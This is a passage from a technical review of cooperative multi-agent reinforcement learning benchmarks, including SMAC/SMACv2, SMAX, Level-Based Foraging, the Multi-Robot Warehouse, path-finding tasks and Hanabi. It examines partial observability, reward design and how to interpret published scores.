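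A result from the original SMAC paper is similarly ambiguous. Samvelyan and colleagues found that QMIX did not need a recurrent network on 3s5z but did need one on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to retreat and shoot repeatedly for at least 100 steps. The recurrent network may help because agents must remember what they observed, or because it can count steps, which a feed-forward network can't do unless it receives the time step. The second explanation fits the value error on 3s_vs_5z with everything hidden, which was only 3.7%, the lowest of any map.

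### When hidden information matters to a team

Randomness makes observations useful, but it doesn't guarantee that agents need each other's information. Ellis and colleagues therefore also require meaningful partial observability, which means that one agent has relevant information that another can't work out for itself.

Consider a scout on a hill and a guard below who must block one of two roads. The enemy picks a road at random, and only the scout can see which. This is meaningful partial observability, because the guard needs what the scout knows. It disappears under any of these changes:

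- The enemy always takes the north road, so the guard can learn this in training.
- The guard can hear which road the enemy is on, so it can work out the answer alone.
- A wall blocks both roads, so the hidden information is no longer relevant.
- The scout can't see the enemy either, so the team has no information to share.

The guard cannot see the enemy's choice in any of the four cases, so a benchmark can be formally partially observable without requiring agents to share anything. Ellis and colleagues argue that this is largely true of SMAC, because its battles vary so little and its wide sight ranges give teammates mostly the same information.

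### SMACv2: new teams and new starting positions

SMACv2 makes three main changes. First, the simulator draws a new team for each battle. Each of the game's three races has two common unit types, drawn with a probability of 45% each, and a special type, drawn with a probability of 10%. For the Terran race, the common types are Marines and Marauders, and the special type is the Medivac. The special types are rare for practical reasons. For example, the Zerg race's Banelings explode on contact, and when there were many of them, agents learned to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy's Banelings to blow up. When the two armies are the same size, they have the same composition. When the enemy army is larger, the simulator draws the extra units from the same distribution.

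The second change is random starting positions. In "reflect" battles, the allies start at random points on one side of the map and the enemies at the mirror-image points. In "surround" battles, the allies start in the centre, with enemies on all four diagonals. The third change replaces SMAC's uniform ranges with the units' true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II. Ellis and colleagues set a minimum attack range of 2 because attacking was too difficult for close-combat units at their true range.

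The code also has an optional viewing cone, which limits an agent's sight to one direction, but the example configuration in the SMACv2 repository turns it off. SMACv2 results from different papers may therefore come from agents that could see different amounts, and readers cannot tell unless the papers report this setting.

In SMAC, agent 3 on a given map always controls the same type of unit. In SMACv2, teams are random, so agent 3 may control a Marine in one battle and a Medivac in the next. About 41% of five-unit Terran teams (1 − 0.9^5) include at least one Medivac. The agent's number no longer indicates its role, so the network has to read the unit's type from the observation. Giving each agent a separate network would not solve this, because each network would have to learn all three types.

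The vectors have the same length for every agent. On the Terran map with five units on each side, *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 82 numbers per observation, 120 numbers for the full state, and 11 actions.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO and an open-loop version of MAPPO for 10 million steps on all 15 SMACv2 scenarios. The open-loop version did not learn a good policy on any of them. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size but very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. The value-prediction experiment was consistent with the open-loop result, since hiding all features raised the error by 12 to 18 percentage points on the five-unit SMACv2 maps, compared with at most 7 points on the SMAC maps.

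To see which changes caused the difficulty, they removed them one at a time from the five-unit scenarios and retrained MAPPO:

- With fixed starting positions, the win rate rose to nearly 100%.
- With only one unit type, the scenarios also became much easier for some types.
- With SMAC's uniform ranges restored, the win rate improved only slightly.
- With a feed-forward network in place of a recurrent one, the win rate fell significantly, but the team still learned reasonable policies.

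Most of the difficulty thus comes from handling many different battles. Of the three changes, only the true ranges give agents different sensors, and they mattered least. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge in one version of the paper that SMACv2 still doesn't require agents to communicate through their actions. Agents learn to group together, and then all see much the same thing. Tessera and colleagues later found no more flow of private information on SMACv2-style maps than on the old ones.

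*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) proposes a different remedy, MessySMAC, which makes observations random and varies how each battle begins. This makes memory more useful because an agent can combine several unreliable observations. The partial observability is meaningful only if a teammate has a better observation that the agent can't obtain for itself.

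### The extended partial observability challenge

Ellis and colleagues added a harder setting to SMACv2, the extended partial observability challenge (EPO), to make agents rely on each other's information. It gives allies different views of the same enemy, even if they stand side by side. For each enemy, it works as follows:

1. The first ally to have the enemy within its sight range is certain to see it, then and later. If several allies spot it at the same step, the simulator picks one of them at random.
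2. At that moment, the simulator makes a separate random draw for every other ally, with a probability *p* of success.
3. An ally whose draw succeeds sees the enemy normally whenever it is in range. An ally whose draw fails can't see that enemy at all, however close it comes.
4. If the first spotter dies, the next ally to have the enemy in range is certain to see it, and the simulator repeats the draw for all the others.

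With *p* = 1, this is ordinary SMACv2. With *p* = 0, only one ally at a time can see each enemy, which is much more severe than *p* = 0.5. In a team of six, an average of 1 + 5*p* allies can see a given enemy, or 3.5 at *p* = 0.5. At that setting, the chance that all five other draws fail is only 1 in 32, so at least two allies can nearly always see the enemy.

The mask of available actions could undermine the challenge, because an ally that can't see enemy 3 could still infer that the enemy is nearby when the mask allows an attack on it. Ellis and colleagues therefore removed the mask and compared the three values of *p* with six allies against five enemies. They also ran versions with five against five and with the mask in place. The teams won less often at *p* = 0 than at *p* = 1, and Ellis and colleagues describe resolving partial observability through communication as the main difficulty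 of the challenge.

But the lower win rate doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from communication. At *p* = 0, most units can no longer see enemies right in front of them, so they lose information they normally use to move and aim. The win rate would fall even if the agents had no way to communicate. The spotter may also be unable to pass on some of what it sees in time through movements and attacks, however well the agents learn.

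For example, suppose a team wins 80% of its battles at *p* = 1 and 30% at *p* = 0. This 50-point gap doesn't show how much the team has learned about communicating. That depends on how often the best team whose agents ignore their teammates' behaviour would win at *p* = 0. If it would also win 30%, the first team has learned nothing useful, but if it would win only 5%, the first team has learned a good deal.

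Two further comparisons at *p* = 0 would help to separate these effects. The first would hide teammates' movements and actions from each agent, which would remove the only means of signalling. If the normal team scored higher than this one, that would suggest that agents were using their teammates' behaviour, although some of the advantage could come from simply keeping formation. The second would give every agent the team's combined observations. The gap between this team's score and the normal team's would measure how much the agents lose by having to signal through their actions. The Speaker-Listener task in the previous section is small enough to calculate such reference scores by hand, but StarCraft battles require training the comparison teams.

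Successful teams may also need only a simple form of communication. In SMAC's original design, agents observe the last actions of allies in view. An agent that can't see enemy 3 may notice that its neighbour is attacking enemy 3 and head in the same direction. The agent is using its neighbour's information, but this requires no agreed code, and the neighbour doesn't have to change its behaviour.

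Other maps create an information gap through the units' abilities. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC-Comm, a set of maps designed to emphasise communication. On one of them, ten Banelings and an Overseer, which is an unarmed flying scout, face a single Roach. If the Overseer finds the Roach first, this helps only if the Banelings respond. This map is closer to the problem of a real mixed team than EPO is, because the same unit always scouts and is physically suited to scouting, whereas in EPO any unit can become the only one that sees an enemy.

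### Scores in 2025 and 2026

SMACv2 is still far from solved. The strongest recent result here is from *MAGIC* (2026), whose new method won 66.5% of battles on the Protoss map with five units on each side. In the same comparison, the next best method won 52.4%, MAPPO 47.5% and QMIX 36.8%. On the old SMAC maps, the new method won between 83.4% (on corridor) and 97.8% (on 3s5z). *MASTARS* (November 2026) used QMIX to record SMACv2 battles as training data and also found that the resulting teams fell well short of a near-100% win rate.

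It is hard to say how much win rates on SMACv2 can still improve. In SMAC, a team that wins every battle on a map shows that 100% is possible. SMACv2's random draws may produce some battles that no team could win, particularly when the enemy has extra units, and nobody can work out the highest achievable win rate from the rules. A score of 66.5% could therefore be closer to the maximum than its distance from 100% suggests.

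Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally outperformed MAPPO on SMACv2, whereas MAPPO leads by more than 10 points in *MAGIC*. According to the SMACv2 code's instructions, results from different versions of StarCraft II are not comparable. Differences in tuning and training time could also affect the results.

Another problem is that the agents don't train directly on the win rate. SMAC's default reward gives points for damage and kills and a bonus for victory, and SMACv2 keeps this design almost unchanged. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as many battles. The paper argues that reward is the better measure in such cases, because the algorithm maximises it. That is reasonable for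 comparing algorithms as optimisers, but the win rate is more relevant for judging whether a team fights well, and Samvelyan and colleagues made it the benchmark's overall goal.

The same paper describes SMAC's rewards as nearly monotonic, so QMIX can represent them well. If that is right, high scores on these maps are weak evidence that a method can solve problems like the two-door task in the first section, where an agent's best action depends on what its teammate does.

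### SMAX: similar battles without StarCraft

StarCraft II is slow to simulate, and Samvelyan and colleagues reported that a single training run took 8 to 16 hours. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced SMAX, an approximate version of SMAC and SMACv2 that runs without the game. SMAX is written in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. With 10,000 battles running in parallel and agents acting at random, it simulated 2.7 million steps per second on 2s3z, compared with 83 for a single copy of the original. This speed makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times and test whether a difference between two methods is due to chance.

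SMAX includes the original scenarios and random ones in the style of SMACv2, but it is a different environment. Rutherford and colleagues simplified the physics and wrote a new opponent that they describe as less exploitable. Researchers can also train both armies, which is difficult with the StarCraft engine. The reward is different too, and *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that half of the total comes from damaging enemies and half from winning.

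Win rates on SMAX's 3s5z and SMAC's 3s5z therefore aren't directly comparable, even though the units have the same names. The open-loop results may not hold in SMAX either, because a fixed sequence of actions that beats the StarCraft AI may fail against a different opponent.

MAPPO and IPPO typically perform about equally well, but Rutherford and colleagues found that MAPPO was significantly better on SMAX. They attribute this to its critic receiving the full state. Like the comparisons in the first section, this result is evidence about training and doesn't show whether agents need each other's information during the battle.

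SMAX remains in regular use. *Oryx* (2025) used its random scenarios to test teams of 5 to 30 units, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) used three of the old fixed line-ups and one random ten-unit scenario. Two of those line-ups, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m, have the same names as SMAC maps on which the open-loop policies failed.

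## Foraging, warehouse and path-finding tasks: adjustable sight, skill levels and separate goals

SMACv2 changed the teams, starting positions and sight ranges together, so separating their effects took extra experiments. The effect of sight is easier to isolate in grid-world tasks, because researchers can change an agent's sight range and leave everything else alone. Two well-known examples are Level-Based Foraging (LBF), in which agents gather food, and the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), in which robots fetch shelves. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) released open-source versions of both in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. Related path-finding tasks give each agent its own destination, which makes it less clear what counts as cooperation.

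### Food that takes two agents

Each agent and each food item in LBF has a whole-number level. At each step an agent can stay put, move one square or try to load food from a neighbouring square. Loading succeeds if the combined level of the agents trying to load an item at the same step is at least the item's level.

Suppose an agent of level 1 and an agent of level 2 share a grid with one food item of level 3 and another of level 1. To collect the level-3 item, both agents must stand beside it and try to load it at the same step, because only their combined level (1 + 2 = 3) is high enough. Either agent can collect the level-1 item alone.

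When agents collect an item, agent *i* earns

*r_i* = (food level × level of agent *i*) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels).

For the large item, the stronger agent earns (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 1/2 and the weaker one earns 1/4. Whoever takes the small item earns 1/4. The rewards in an episode add up to 1 if the team collects everything.

Levels are a mild form of physical heterogeneity. All agents have the same sensors and moves, and a level-2 agent can do everything a level-1 agent can, so there is little reason to divide labour by ability. In the "coop" variant, every item is so heavy that all the agents must load it together.

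By default, each agent observes the whole grid as a list of the position and level of every food item and agent. Researchers can shrink this view, and the setting appears in the task's name. In Foraging-2s-8x8-2p-2f-coop, "2s" means that agents see two squares in each direction, and the rest means an 8×8 grid, two players, two food items and forced cooperation. Each agent's 5×5 window covers at most 39% of the grid. The simulator replaces the position and level of anything outside the window with (−1, −1, 0). It does the same for collected food, so an agent can't tell whether an item is gone or just out of sight.

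The small window makes food harder to find but doesn't make loading harder, because two agents beside the same item are never more than two squares apart in either direction, so each is always inside the other's window. But they can get stuck before they reach the same item. If each finds a different item that needs both of them and stays there for help, they will wait until the episode ends. This is meaningful partial observability, because each knows something the other needs, but they have no message channel to share it.

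### What happens when sight shrinks

Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including two pairs of foraging tasks that differ only in how far the agents can see. The table gives the highest average reward each algorithm reached, where 1 means the team always collected all the food. IA2C and MAA2C are counterparts of IPPO and MAPPO that use A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method. IQL learns action values for each agent separately. VDN adds the agents' values, whereas QMIX mixes them, and COMA estimates how much each agent's action contributed.

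| Algorithm | 8×8, two agents, forced cooperation: full sight | Same, 5×5 window | 10×10, three agents: full sight | Same, 5×5 window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| IA2C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| MAPPO | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| IPPO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| QMIX | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| VDN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| IQL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
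| MADDPG | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| COMA | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The smaller window barely lowered the best teams' scores. The two PPO methods lost 15 to 28 points, but MAA2C's agents acted on the same limited view and lost at most 4. That view was enough for a nearly perfect score, so most of the PPO methods' loss came from how they learned. Their settings may explain part of this loss, because Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm on a larger foraging task with full sight. MADDPG scored higher with the smaller window on both grids, perhaps because a short list of nearby objects is easier to learn from.

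The score is also only a rough measure of the effect of limited sight. An item earns the same reward no matter when the team collects it, and GitHub's *lb-foraging* sets a default limit of 50 steps per episode, so a team that needs 45 steps to find everything scores the same as one that needs 15. Limited sight could slow a team down a great deal without affecting its score. The time taken to collect all the food would be a better test.

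### Warehouse robots that see one square ahead

RWARE's robots carry whole shelves to a workstation, where people would take out the goods. The simulator keeps a list of requested shelves, by default as many as there are robots. A robot earns 1 point when it finds a requested shelf, loads it and carries it to a goal location. The simulator then requests another shelf at random. The robot has to return the first shelf to an empty place before it can fetch another, and it earns nothing for the return. A robot that acts at random rarely completes a delivery, so there is very little reward early in training.

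By default, each robot sees a 3×3 square centred on itself. This covers 9 of the 110 squares in the smallest warehouse, which PyPI's *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)* lists as 10 by 11. The observation has 71 numbers. Eight describe the robot itself, including its position on the map. Each of the nine squares has seven more, which show whether it contains a robot, which way that robot faces, whether it contains a shelf and whether that shelf has been requested. A robot can't see whether its neighbour is carrying anything. Papoudakis and colleagues mention a list of requests in one description of the observation, but their item-by-item account omits it. By that account, a robot learns that a shelf is wanted only when the robot is next to or underneath it.

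Robots therefore often have information that would help a teammate. For example, a robot already carrying a shelf may pass another requested shelf while an empty robot searches the far side of the warehouse. Unless researchers turn on the optional communication channel, the loaded robot has almost no way to share what it saw, so even an ideal team might gain little from this private information.

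RWARE and InstaDeep's *Robot Warehouse*, a version written in JAX, handle collisions differently. With a 3×3 view, two robots facing each other with one free square between them can't see each other, and both may drive into it. RWARE lets one of them through, giving priority to moves that keep traffic flowing. In *Robot Warehouse*, a collision ends the episode for every robot. The same 3×3 view is therefore a much greater handicap there, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

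All the robots in the standard task are alike. A project page on Ecosyste.ms describes a variant with two types, automated guided vehicles (AGVs) and pickers, and a choice between partial and global observation. The variant would let researchers change the mix of robots separately from how much each robot observes.

### The 25 tasks of 2020

In the 2020 comparison, MAPPO did best on all three warehouse tasks. In 500-step episodes, it averaged 21.2 deliveries with two robots in the smallest warehouse, 49.4 with four robots there, and 27.0 with four robots in a larger one. IPPO averaged 20.2, 31.8 and 19.8. MAPPO's global critic thus helped much more with four robots than with two. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that four robots get stuck in the narrow passages more often, so training with information about the whole warehouse helps.

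Under MAPPO, teams of four robots also made slightly more deliveries per robot than teams of two (12.4 against 10.6). The request list doubles along with the number of robots, which makes requested shelves easier to find, so the increase doesn't mean that the robots helped one another.

IQL, VDN and QMIX averaged less than one delivery per episode in every warehouse task. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that methods that split a team value among agents need more frequent rewards. However, they trained IQL, VDN and QMIX for 4 million steps and the PPO and A2C methods for 40 million, reasoning that the first three reuse old experience.

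No algorithm scored best on every task. One of the two A2C methods had the best or joint best score on every foraging task, QMIX led on Simple Spread, and VDN led on SMAC's MMM2 map. Parameter sharing raised average scores in all the environments except some simple matrix games, and it helped most where rewards were rare.

### What the 2025 benchmark changed

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on harder versions of these tasks. They trained all the algorithms for the same number of steps, 10 million for foraging and 40 million for the warehouse. All seven foraging tasks limit the agents' sight.

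| Foraging task | Largest share of the grid an agent sees | Best score | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 3 agents, 2 food items | 39% | 0.98 (MAA2C) | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 9×9, 3 agents, 2 food items | 31% | 0.60 (QPLEX) | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 12×12, 2 agents, 2 food items | 17% | 0.98 (QPLEX) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 11×11, 3 agents, 2 food items | 67% | 0.08 (QMIX) | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 20×20, 5 agents, 3 food items | 56% | 0.78 (MAA2C) | 0.57 | 0.01 |
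| 25×25, 8 agents, 5 food items | 46% | 0.52 (MAA2C) | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 30×30, 7 agents, 4 food items | 25% | 0.71 (MAA2C) | 0.57 | 0.06 |

QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX. The shares follow from the window sizes in the tasks' names.

Agents almost solved the task in which they see 17% of the grid and failed at the one in which they see 67%, so the share of the grid that is hidden doesn't explain the difficulty. The number of agents who must load an item together is a more likely cause. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe large foraging tasks as ones in which all agents must eat the target simultaneously, although the task names in their results don't include the "coop" label. The many scores of exactly zero on the three-agent tasks also suggest forced cooperation, since agents that could collect small items alone would usually pick up something. If so, the score of 0.98 on the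 8×8 grid is progress, because in 2020 no algorithm learned a forced-cooperation task with three or more agents.

The warehouse tasks were also harder, with only half as many requests as robots, and MAPPO lost its lead. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, it averaged 17.1 deliveries, compared with 27.9 for MAT-DEC (which uses a transformer network), 27.4 for CDS and 24.1 for HAPPO. But MAT-DEC's average has a margin of ±19.7. In the larger warehouse, MAT-DEC delivered nothing, while HAPPO averaged 9.7 deliveries and MAPPO 4.1.

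HAPPO was the only method in the study that gave each agent its own network, and CDS encourages agents to behave differently. Identical robots may therefore benefit from behaving differently, for example by each searching its own part of the warehouse. The evidence for this is weak, because both methods differ from MAPPO in other ways.

The equal training budgets also help with the question left over from 2020. QMIX still delivered essentially nothing after 40 million steps, so too little training was probably not its main problem. Papadopoulos and colleagues nonetheless dispute the earlier conclusion about rare rewards, partly because QPLEX averaged 11.7 deliveries on one warehouse task. That average had a margin of ±10.8 over five training runs, so it shows that QPLEX can sometimes learn the task, but not that it does so reliably.

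### Every agent has its own destination

In multi-agent path-finding, each agent has its own start and destination, and all must arrive without colliding. POGEMA, whose grid windows appeared in the first section, is a fast simulator for this problem. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2026) lists it as handling more than 500 agents on automatically generated maps, but without agents of different kinds. Its agents have different goals, but they belong to one type by the swap test from the first section, because swapping two agents' destinations along with their positions and names changes nothing. A single network can guide them all if each agent's observation includes its own destination.

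CAMAR moves path-finding from a grid to continuous space. Every object is a circle, and walls are made of many small circles. Each agent observes the nearest objects within a window and the direction to its own goal, but not where its neighbours are heading. When two agents meet in a corridor, which one should back up depends on both destinations, and each agent knows only its own and has to guess the other's from its movements.

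Agents in CAMAR can differ in size and in how they move. Some can accelerate in any direction, while others have to turn and drive forward like wheeled robots. Pshenitsyn and colleagues tested mixed teams in only one small scenario. Two agents meet in a narrow corridor with a side chamber that only the smaller one fits into, so the larger one has to wait for it to move aside. Using separate networks instead of a shared one raised IPPO's success rate from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowered MAPPO's from 0.5 to 0.0. Pshenitsyn and colleagues attribute MAPPO's result to a critic that could not handle larger and more varied inputs.

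These rates are hard to interpret because success in CAMAR is the share of agents at their goals when the episode ends. With two agents, a rate of 0.5 could mean that both reach their goals in half the episodes, or that one always does and the other never does. Only the first case would be evidence that the agents had learned to give way.

The main experiments used 8 or 32 agents with shared networks. On maps with random obstacles, MAPPO brought 83% of agents to their goals and IPPO 41%. In mazes, MAPPO brought 57% and IPPO 21%. A classical planner that computed each agent's route separately, ignoring the others, reached 69% in mazes and beat every learned method, though it had the advantage of planning over the whole map. Even so, much of the score in mazes evidently depends on finding a route, which an agent can do without cooperation.

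### Apples for one, oranges for another

Agents may also have different goals. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, studied whether an agent can learn when a partner is worth working with. They trained one agent at a time for ad hoc teamwork, which means working with teammates it has not trained with.

In the adapted cooperative reaching task, two agents on a grid earn a reward by meeting at one of four corners. Each corner is worth 1 or 0, and its value can differ between the agents. A tile in the centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. In the adapted version of Level-Based Foraging (LBF), the food consists of apples, oranges and plums, and each agent earns rewards only for certain kinds. Both agents have level 1, so they must work together to collect a level 2 fruit.

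The learner sees the whole map and a noisy signal of what its teammate values. Their goals may overlap fully, partly or not at all. A goal is worth pursuing if the learner values it and can either reach it alone or expect help from a teammate who values it too. In cooperative reaching, if the teammate comes to a corner the learner values with probability *p*, going there is worth *p* on average, so the learner should choose that corner over the centre whenever *p* is above 0.2. An agent that can't tell what its teammate's goals are should therefore often risk going to a corner, even though this will be the wrong choice whenever their goals don't overlap.

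Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared their method, GRILL, with ordinary PPO and two methods that model the teammate. LIAM predicts what the teammate observes and does, and OMG infers the teammate's next subgoal. GRILL first imitates recordings of scripted agents to learn how to carry out each goal, then uses PPO to learn which goal to choose. It is based on the idea that everyone fetches an apple the same way, but whether to fetch one depends on who wants apples.

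GRILL earned more reward than the other methods in both tasks. In cooperative reaching, all methods performed almost as well as a reference policy with access to everyone's goals when those goals at least partly overlapped. With no overlap, all methods did considerably worse, and PPO chose the right tile less than 30% of the time. In the fruit task, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, but it leaned towards working alone and passed up achievable joint goals slightly more often than the other methods.

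A second experiment made the teammate's goals harder to observe. GRILL-M, a version of GRILL that also learns to predict the teammate's actions, earned 5.5% more reward than GRILL when the signal about those goals had the usual small amount of noise. It earned 95.2% more with much more noise and 142.6% more with no signal. Modelling a teammate is thus most useful when the agent has to infer the teammate's goals from its behaviour. The experiments covered only two agents, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues left tasks in which agents see only part of the map for later work.

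### One reward or several

As the first section explained, agents in a Dec-POMDP can have separate jobs if the team reward is the sum of the rewards for each job. In path-finding, every agent would receive *R* = *r_1* + … + *r_n*, where *r_i* is what agent *i* earns for reaching its own destination. If each agent instead receives only its own *r_i*, the task is a partially observable stochastic game, the more general model that Taylor-Davies and colleagues use. It has no single best joint policy, because a policy that is better for one agent may be worse for another.

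LBF and RWARE can be run with either a common reward or separate rewards. Both simulators produce a separate reward for each agent, but Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0* explains that the group's training library adds these up by default and gives every agent the total. COMA, VDN and QMIX work only with a common reward, while IPPO and MAPPO can use separate ones.

The choice between summed and separate rewards can change which behaviour is rewarded. If the agents of levels 1 and 2 are given a single food item of level 2, the stronger agent can load it alone and earn 1. If the weaker agent helps, the stronger one earns 2/3 and the weaker one 1/3. The total is the same either way, so a summed reward doesn't depend on whether the weaker agent helps. With separate rewards, the weaker agent gains by joining in, and the stronger one gains by loading the food before the other arrives. This is why Agents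 Lab's *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* calls LBF a mixed cooperative-competitive game.

According to the same page, no warehouse robot can benefit at another's expense, so the sum of all rewards is a fair measure even when each robot learns only from its own reward. This is roughly right when there are plenty of requests, but with two robots and a single requested shelf, as in one of the hard tasks, the robot that takes the shelf keeps the other from earning that point.

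Summing rewards also makes it harder to assign credit. In a team of four equally productive warehouse robots, three quarters of each robot's reward comes from deliveries by the others.

CAMAR combines the two approaches. At every step, an agent earns 0.5 for being at its own goal and another 0.5 if all agents are at theirs. Suppose an agent could push through a corridor and spend the last 80 steps at its goal, but would permanently block its partner. It would earn 40. If it instead waited 20 steps so that both could arrive, it would earn 1 per step for 60 steps, or 60 in total. Without the collective bonus, waiting would earn only 30, less than the selfish choice. In the mazes, however, the typical episode ended with at least one agent short of its goal, whichever method had trained the team, so the agents must rarely have received this bonus.

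The corner task shows most clearly how the learner's best action depends on the reward. When the agents' goals don't overlap, Taylor-Davies and colleagues count heading for a corner as a mistake by the learner, because it can earn 0.2 in the centre and nothing at a corner its teammate won't visit. If both agents instead received the sum of their rewards, the learner should go to the corner that only its teammate values, because meeting there would earn the pair 1, while two separate visits to the centre would earn at most 0.4.

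## Hanabi and OvercookedV2: hidden information and unfamiliar partners

Most scores in the sections above come from agents playing with their training partners. These scores can be misleading when a team has to share hidden information, because agents that train together can develop a private code that no other agent can interpret. In Hanabi, a card game, and OvercookedV2, a cooking game, agents have information that their partners need. Researchers use these games to test whether agents can also share that information with partners from separate training runs.

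### The rules of Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each in order from 1 to 5. Players see every hand except their own. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each colour. Players hold five cards each, or four in games with four or five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge* and released a simulator for it.

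On each turn, a player takes one of three actions:

- Hint: the player spends one of the team's eight information tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand, such as "your first and third cards are red".
- Discard: the player throws away a card, draws a new one and regains a token for the team.
- Play: the player puts down a card, perhaps without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour's stack, it stays there. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also earns back a token.

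The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. The team earns a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) notes that even perfect players can't average 25, because some shuffles make that score impossible.

The simulator sends each agent a string of bits that encodes the other players' hands and everything public, such as the stacks and the remaining tokens, but not the agent's own cards. By default, the bits also include what past hints have established about those cards. After the hint "your first card is red", for example, they record that the first card is red and that the others are not. Agents therefore don't have to remember hints, although researchers can turn this record off. The agent replies with a number that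 represents its action. A two-player game has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five ranks.

Hanabi is a clear case of meaningful partial observability, since each player has to choose between cards that only their teammates can see. As in MPE's Simple Reference, the players have identical abilities and differ only in what they know. But agents in Simple Reference can send messages without giving anything up, whereas a hint in Hanabi uses up a token and a turn, and the private information changes whenever somebody draws a card.

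The team also has too few hints to identify every card. In a two-player game, it wants to play 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25 surplus. At least eight of these are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, so the team can discard at most 17 cards for tokens. With the eight starting tokens and four more from completed stacks, it can give at most 29 hints. Fully identifying a card usually takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank. A hint can cover several cards at once, but good teams still need to convey more than each hint's literal content.

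### What one hint can convey

Suppose Ann and Ben have just started a two-player game, and Ann tells Ben that only his first card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so based on the literal hint alone, the card has about a 30% chance of being playable. Ben can refine this estimate by looking at Ann's hand. He can also consider why Ann used a token on this card. If she gives such hints only for cards that are ready to play, it must be a red 1, and he can play it immediately. The team then doesn't need to use another token to tell him the rank.

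Bard and colleagues describe a more sophisticated move that experienced players call a finesse. Ann tells a third player, Cal, that he has a 2. It is the red 2, which isn't playable because the red 1 hasn't been played yet, but Cal will probably assume that Ann means a playable 2. Ben, who plays before Cal, expects Cal to make this mistake and wonders why Ann would cause it. The only sensible explanation is that Ben himself holds the red 1, perhaps as his newest card. He plays it, Cal plays the red 2, and the team has used one token to play two cards.

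Ben and Cal can work out these meanings by thinking about Ann's reasons. Other conventions have no such basis and work only because everybody has agreed on them. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, is an extreme example. Each hand has four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations for a player: play or discard one of the four. HatBot numbers these from 0 to 7 and works as follows:

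1. All players use the same rule to find the best recommendation for any hand they can see.
2. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four players and takes the remainder after dividing by 8.
3. This remainder determines which of four players receives the hint and whether it concerns colour or rank, which gives exactly eight possibilities.
4. Each of the four players can see the other three hands, subtracts their numbers, and is left with their own.

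If the recommendations are 3, 5, 1 and 6, for example, the sum is 15 and the remainder is 7. The player with recommendation 3 sees the hands that produce 5, 1 and 6, which add up to 12, and only adding 3 gives a remainder of 7. The other three players work out their recommendations the same way, so one hint advises all four. WTFWThat, a bot that uses a related code, averaged 24.89 points with five players, but its hints would make little sense to somebody who didn't know the code.

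### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's self-play score is what it earns with the partners it trained with. To measure cross-play, researchers train several teams separately and then mix them. Usually the training runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made by the program. If run 1 produces players *a_1* and *b_1*, run 2 produces players *a_2* and *b_2*, and *J* is a pair's average score, then the cross-play score of the two runs is

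XP = ½ [*J*(*a_1*, *b_2*) + *J*(*a_2*, *b_1*)].

Researchers average cross-play scores over many pairs of runs. The gap is the difference between the average self-play and cross-play scores. The goal of zero-shot coordination is to achieve high cross-play scores without letting the partners practise together.

Bard and colleagues took the ten best two-player Hanabi agents from separate runs of an actor-critic method. Each scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when the agents played with each other, and some agents scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. Scores fell because the agents had learned different conventions. One agent used colour hints to indicate that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. A player who mistakes one convention for the other will play the wrong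 cards, and three wrong plays reduce the score to 0 regardless of earlier progress.

"The Hanabi Challenge" proposed a more forgiving test, in which an agent first watches ten games between its future teammates. The paper's own agents could not use these examples, so the scores for mixed teams measure only how well the agents' existing conventions happened to match.

### Arbitrary and grounded signals

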